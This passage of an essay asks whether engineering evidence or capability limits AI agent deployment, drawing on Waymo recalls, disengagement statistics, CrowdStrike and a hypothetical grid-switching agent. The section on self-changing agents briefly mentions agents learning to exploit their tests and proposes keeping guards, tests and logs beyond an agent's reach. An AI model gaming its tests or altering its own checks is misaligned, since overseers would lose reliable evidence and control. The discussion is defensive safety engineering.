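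Jang also found that the companies' descriptions often omit important facts. Using only the descriptions, Jang's method classified 18 percent of crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to involve the police, because the descriptions of those crashes did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every recorded airbag deployment. Other companies do not publish comparable mileage, so nobody can repeat the comparison for them. IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

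There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to show the same for deaths alone, although its total is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

### Failures that appeared as Waymo expanded

An error that happens once in a million miles would probably not appear in a small trial, but it would happen about four times a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Several of Waymo's errors became public only as the company grew.

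In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In May 2026, Waymo also recalled cars because of a problem with flooded roads. About two weeks later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, SFist (2026) reported.

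Freeways caused Waymo the most trouble. The company began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025 but suspended them in May 2026 after cars entered stretches closed for construction (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July.

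The problem returned between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways everywhere. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes, though it still had no final fix. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

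Waymo's good record covers only city streets, so no one could have predicted the freeway failures from it. California closed this stage because of 11 near misses, none of which involved a collision or an injury. That was reasonable, because road workers behind a closure rely on cars staying out, much as a repair crew relies on its line staying dead. The earlier decision to reopen freeways looks less justified, since the failure returned within about three months. All the cars had the same weakness, so this was a common-cause failure across the fleet.

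### Counting failures and checking repairs

Reliability engineers use a procedure called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure, find its cause, correct it and check whether failures became rarer. Waymo's school bus and freeway corrections show why the last step matters.

Checking whether a correction worked requires a failure rate, so the record must include exposure in the field as well as failures. Waymo's school bus incidents continued after its correction, but the company was also driving much more. Without the mileage, we cannot tell whether the incidents became more frequent. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported self-driving incidents rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell slightly, though chance could explain either trend.

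California also makes companies report disengagements by their test cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) defines these as cases where the technology fails or the test driver has to take control to operate the car safely. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 in their work on AI reliability.

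| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Clear trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.1 percent lower | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 7.0 percent lower | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 13.6 percent lower | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 0.8 percent higher | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many in 98,000 miles, so its rate was seven times as high.

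To estimate each trend, Pan and colleagues used this model for month t:

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate is falling. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 40 percent over two years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.011 under the usual assumption that disengagements occur independently at the modelled rate. That puts the estimate almost two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

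But Waymo's monthly counts had 2.03 times as much variance as that assumption implies. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.03, about 1.4, to 0.016. The change over two years could then plausibly range from a fall of about 70 percent to a rise of about 30 percent. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement, but for Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommended further monitoring instead of a claim of progress.

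The switching agent's errors could cluster in the same way, for instance if one wrong note in its memory affected a week of commands. Disengagements are counted only when a driver takes over, so the data omit dangerous moments when nobody did. The agent's operator would have to interpret override counts with similar care, because a drop may mean that the agent has improved or that dispatchers have stopped paying attention.

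### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the switching agent's supplier replaces its model every four months, and each version issues about 3,300 commands at one site. If none of those commands is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 9 in 10,000 on that version's failure rate, but the limit is 1 in 10,000. After three years, the operator has used nine versions and has only about a ninth of the evidence it needs for each.

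Adding the records together would show only that the nine versions met the limit on average, and the newest could still be much worse than the others. Waymo's crash figures have the same problem because they combine all its software releases. The company assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one version | Evidence about it keeps accumulating | The operator forgoes improvements and repairs |
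| Run regression tests | They take weeks instead of years | They cover only the situations in the test set |
| Agree on a change control plan | The regulator approves a type of change in advance | Somebody must be able to describe the change beforehand |

Freezing a version works only if the supplier keeps it available. It also means missing large gains while models improve quickly. If the time horizons that METR measures continued to double every four months, a version frozen for three years would end up nine doublings behind. Even though the version stayed the same, the evidence about it would gradually lose value as the network and the dispatchers' habits changed.

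Regression testing means running a new version on old cases, especially those that earlier versions got wrong. For the switching agent, engineers could replay 30,000 recorded situations and compare the two versions' commands. At a minute each, this would take three weeks on one computer. If the versions differed in 300 cases, people would need to study only those. If none of the differences was dangerous, the rule of three would limit newly introduced dangerous commands to about 1 in 10,000. However, a recording doesn't change in response to the new version's commands, so replay has the same weakness as shadow running when testing long plans.

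Once the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan for a medical device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. In its final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke detector for a new type of scanner, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fresh test set.

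Such a plan suits a stroke detector better than a general agent, because the supplier of a general model often cannot predict what its next version will be able to do. The operator and regulator could instead agree on what must stay the same. A new model might go into service without a full review if it keeps the same permissions, guard and operating envelope, passes the replay test, and spends two months advising before it acts.

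This arrangement works best for the part of the safety case that covers danger to repair crews, because that part relies on the guard and the locks, which a new model leaves unchanged. The operator would have to collect evidence about storm plans again for each new model.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent that learns from its own work makes the update problem worse. If the switching agent revised itself every week, each version would issue about 190 commands. A week without a dangerous command would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.6 percent.

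Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change that an agent makes to itself as a repair. Engineers would give each change a version number, test it independently and compare the failure record before and after, and a person would confirm any important change. Pan and colleagues propose these checks because an update can damage older abilities, and a higher test score may only mean the agent has learned to exploit the test.

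An operator could follow this advice by keeping the working agent fixed while a copy learns from the working agent's records and proposes changes. Engineers would test these changes as a batch once or twice a year. Neither the agent nor the copy should be able to alter the guard, the tests or the logs. The agent's notes need similar control because they also affect its later commands.

A superintelligent agent might propose an improvement that no engineer understands. Engineers could still test its results and keep the guard in place, but they could not predict from the change itself where the new version might fail. The more an update depends on such improvements, the stronger the case for treating it as a new agent and returning it to shadow running.

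### Sending updates to a few sites first

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million of them, including computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres.

The update was a small file of rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike later found that a rule type in the file expected 21 inputs, while the program on the computers supplied 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the last input, so the program never needed to read it.

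CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program but sent files of detection rules to everyone at once. Changing an agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour as much as changing its model, so an operator could repeat this mistake by testing each new model carefully but sending these other changes straight to every site.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a few thousand computers, it would almost certainly have seen the crashes and stopped. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files. Rare errors take longer to find. Suppose 100 networks use the switching agent, and an update makes one command in 1,000 dangerous. Three trial sites would issue about 580 commands in a week and have a 44 percent chance of seeing the error. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take about five weeks, or about a year if the error affected one command in 10,000.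 Operators may not be able to wait that long if the update repairs a security flaw that attackers are already using.

Operators also need a way to undo a faulty update. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed at every startup before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The switching agent's previous version should therefore stay on a separate machine at each site, where a faulty update cannot disable it.

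## Whether engineering or capability limits deployment

Engineering limits deployment before capability does when an agent could do the work but the evidence, the connection to equipment or the approval is missing. This can happen because trial sites, replay tests and staged authority take time, and the agent may be good enough for the job long before they are finished.

Engineering would limit deployment of the hypothetical switching agent if its operator, given a much better model, still had to wait for 30,000 safe proposals, new voltage sensors and a regulator's decision. If all of those were ready but the agent's storm plans were worse than the dispatchers', capability would be the limit, and more safety work would not bring deployment closer.

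*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) expresses the missing evidence as a formula:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The verification gap limits deployment whenever it is above zero. It does not depend on whether the agent's decisions were right, so an agent that has never made a mistake can still have a gap. An agent with more authority requires more verification, so an operator can also close the gap by reducing the agent's authority.

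### Waiting for the evidence or going ahead without it

Missing evidence stops a deployment only if somebody blocks it. A regulator can do this, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving, and so can an insurer, a court or the operator. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal verification, notes that organisations already use agents in health care, law and finance, although it rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low.

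Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They sort work into four zones, shown here with invented examples from the power network.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: routine switching behind a guard | Runaway risk zone: long storm plans |
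| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a cable, then testing it | Pure tacit zone: sensing that a crew is too tired to continue |

Catalini and colleagues expect firms in the runaway risk zone to deploy unverified agents, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Their model is theoretical and covers the whole economy, and it probably fits power networks less well than office work. A grid company whose agent kills a repair crew faces lawsuits and action by its regulator, so it bears more of the consequences than a firm whose agent writes bad reports.

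A system can also gain legal approval before there is evidence to support it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes what is legally sufficient from what an independent verifier could check. A developer's documents might satisfy the law even if no outsider had enough access to the model to confirm them.

### Why engineering may bind first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that deployment will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from organisations adopting them, and expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They argue that safety limits how quickly AI is deployed where errors could do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such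 as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took only a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and revising the software, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round much beyond the last. Capability also limited deployment. For much of that time the cars could not drive well enough, partly because safety precautions limited the experience they could learn from.

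In another of their examples, hospitals deployed a tool without good evidence that it worked. The tool, made by the hospital software company Epic, predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know when the prediction was needed. Hospitals were using the tool before anyone found this mistake.

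*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the normal-technology thesis and adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system and would apply even if AI began to improve itself. This is the strongest part of the argument, because an agent that must be tested in winter storms has to wait for them, however intelligent it is.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a "capability-deployment verification gap", in which an agent performs well under controlled conditions but the organisation cannot verify its behaviour with live data. The supporting figures come from business software. Forrester found that about three-quarters of enterprises were adopting agents but only a small minority had them in production, and Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner's reasons include rising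 costs and unclear business value as well as poor risk controls, so these figures are weak evidence about safety-critical systems such as power grids.

Sifakis makes a better argument about testing, citing experiments in which AI agents that coped with the hardest cases did not reliably cope with easier ones, contrary to what engineers often assume. A car that handles a complicated intersection, for example, may fail at a simpler one. If the switching agent has the same weakness, a perfect record in simulated storms is poor evidence of how it will perform on a calm day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds fewer established practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of their development.

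Scientific research offers a measured comparison. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives more of the results:

- 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.
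- 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.
- Of those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

In physical fields, checking AI output means doing the experiment, as Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* after interviewing Codreanu. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many delays in drug development to policy and operations.

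The survey does not show that checking has become the main bottleneck for most scientists. Fewer than half reported a shift to later stages, and someone who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking still saves the other three quarters. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

### Agents that do the safety engineering

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. It concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if companies must build robots and refit factories, but thinks companies could overcome them with intellectual and bureaucratic help from AI.

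Much safety engineering is the kind of desk work that agents are improving at fastest. Agents could list hazards, write a guard and its proof, build a simulator, and revise the safety case after every change. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents could make formal verification cheap enough to use on many components that engineers could not previously verify.

Agents could also redesign equipment so that their work is easier to check. On the example network, voltage sensors on every line and locks that report their positions would make the guard less dependent on the permit register. An agent might design these changes in a day, but technicians would still have to install the equipment at 40 substations.

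*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that in an open and changing system nobody can generally certify that the requirements and the model of the world are right. Adding more reviewing agents does not remove the risk of error if they all work from the same incomplete documents. A hundred agents could check the guard's proof without noticing that the network diagram omits the household generator, whereas operating the real system might reveal the omission.

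The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace of deployment. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This figure is better evidence about using AI for advice than for control, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without permission, but nobody can connect an agent to a circuit breaker without the network operator's consent. Even so, a dispatcher who copies a storm plan from a chatbot has given it some influence over the network without a safety case.

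Competition could also weaken an operator's caution. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to cut safety costs are common, and cite steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say these races end once regulation makes companies pay for poor safety. They also observe that Waymo, with its strong safety record, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber, but three companies are too few to establish a general rule.

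Their essay excludes military AI, whereas the AI Futures Project expects the military to be one of the most important adopters. The project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, but the contracts alone do not show how much authority the military will give to agents. War changes how much risk is acceptable as well as the pressure to deploy agents. A country whose grid is under attack could reasonably use an agent with little evidence that it is safe if the likely alternative were a long blackout. Attackers may add to that pressure because they do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*.

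### What a tenfold speed-up would save

Suppose approval takes five years, with three years of analysis followed by two of field exposure. If agents make the analysis ten times faster, approval takes:

3 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.3 years

Even instant analysis would leave two years, so automating the desk work alone can speed up approval by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions, includes a more detailed model of scientific research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), automating all non-physical work would raise output 15 to 16 times in some computational fields but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. Field exposure takes up the same share of the five-year approval, but the simple calculation gives a lower figure than Anthropic's,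 perhaps because Anthropic holds the research budget constant, so laboratories could spend what they save on more physical work. The model's estimates for current AI are much lower, about 2 times in computing and 1.4 times in chemistry, and none of these gains has yet been observed.

An operator could likewise spend more to shorten field exposure. The figures below are invented, and assume that the three parts follow one another.

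| Part of the field exposure | Original time | Shortened time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 30,000 safe commands | 12 months at 3 sites | 1.2 months | Use 30 sites |
| Experience enough storms | 6 months | 3 months | Replace half with simulation |
| See how dispatchers' habits change | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| **Total** | **24 months** | **10.2 months** | |

If the analysis took 3.6 months, approval would take 13.8 months instead of five years. The operator could also use a newer model. If the supplier releases a new version every four months, the agent would be three versions old at approval instead of 15.

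Adding sites carries almost no risk while the agent only proposes commands. Once the agent operates switches, adding sites is safe only if errors are detected quickly. If a fault took three months to detect, the faulty agent would issue 7,500 commands in that time across three sites, or 75,000 across 30 sites.

The saving from simulation is more doubtful. Sifakis gives simulated miles little weight on their own as evidence that a car is safe. Engineers also need some real storms to check a storm simulator, so simulation can replace later storms more easily than the first ones.

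Better models might learn a job from less experience, but they would still have to demonstrate a low failure rate. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, and sees no reason why AI could not become equally efficient. But a teenager can get a licence after a short test partly because society has long experience of how human drivers behave. Without strong prior evidence, an agent needs the same number of safe commands to demonstrate a low failure rate, whether it learned the job in an hour or a year.

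### How the limit differs between settings

How hard it is to approve an agent for a job depends heavily on how quickly errors show, whether people can undo them, and whether a simple guard can stop them. The last column below is a judgement about late 2026.

| Work | When errors show | Can people undo them? | Is there a simple guard? | Probable tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a sandbox | Within minutes if tests cover them | Yes | Yes, automated tests | Capability |
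| Reconnecting lines after repairs | Sometimes only when someone is hurt | No | Yes, power tracing and locks | Engineering |
| Planning for a storm | Hours later, if at all | Partly | Only for some rules | Both |
| Driving on freeways | Usually within seconds | No | Partly, such as emergency braking | Both |
| Adjusting treatment on a ward | After minutes or months | Often not | Partly, such as dose limits | Engineering |
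| Operating a nuclear reactor | After seconds or hours | Not after serious damage | Yes, automatic shutdown | Engineering and law |

A good guard does not guarantee early deployment, since US rules still reserve a reactor's controls for licensed people. In freeway driving, the engineering and capability limits can be hard to separate. Waymo's cars could not always recognise closed lanes, but the company learned how serious this was only from operating them.

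Developers can train an agent on errors that appear quickly, and assessors can count them. Both the agent's ability and the evidence for it take longer to develop when errors appear slowly.

### Where agents still lack the ability

Approval would not help a robot that cannot join a damaged cable in the rain. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of general AI models in physical machines, reports that modest disturbances such as sensor noise or a change in lighting can cause wrong actions. Operators often manage the risk by running the machines slowly, keeping them within set areas, supervising them or controlling them remotely. These measures are partly caution about rare failures, but a machine that acts wrongly when the lighting changes also lacks a skill the job requires.

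Laboratories have a similar problem. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, so a shortage of robots may hold back research that an agent could already plan.

Judgement is harder to assess, particularly where feedback is slow or absent. Models still fell short on such work in METR's and Epoch AI's tests. Scientists told Anthropic that generating ideas was the most important activity for new discoveries, but Radar Digital reports that it made up only 4.2 percent of scientific sessions in Claude. The ideas may have been poor, or scientists may need new ideas less often than they need data analysed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a Google system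 in which agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

Laboratory work eventually shows whether the experts chose well, but a dispatcher who rejects the switching agent's storm plan usually never learns how it would have worked, because the same conditions do not recur.
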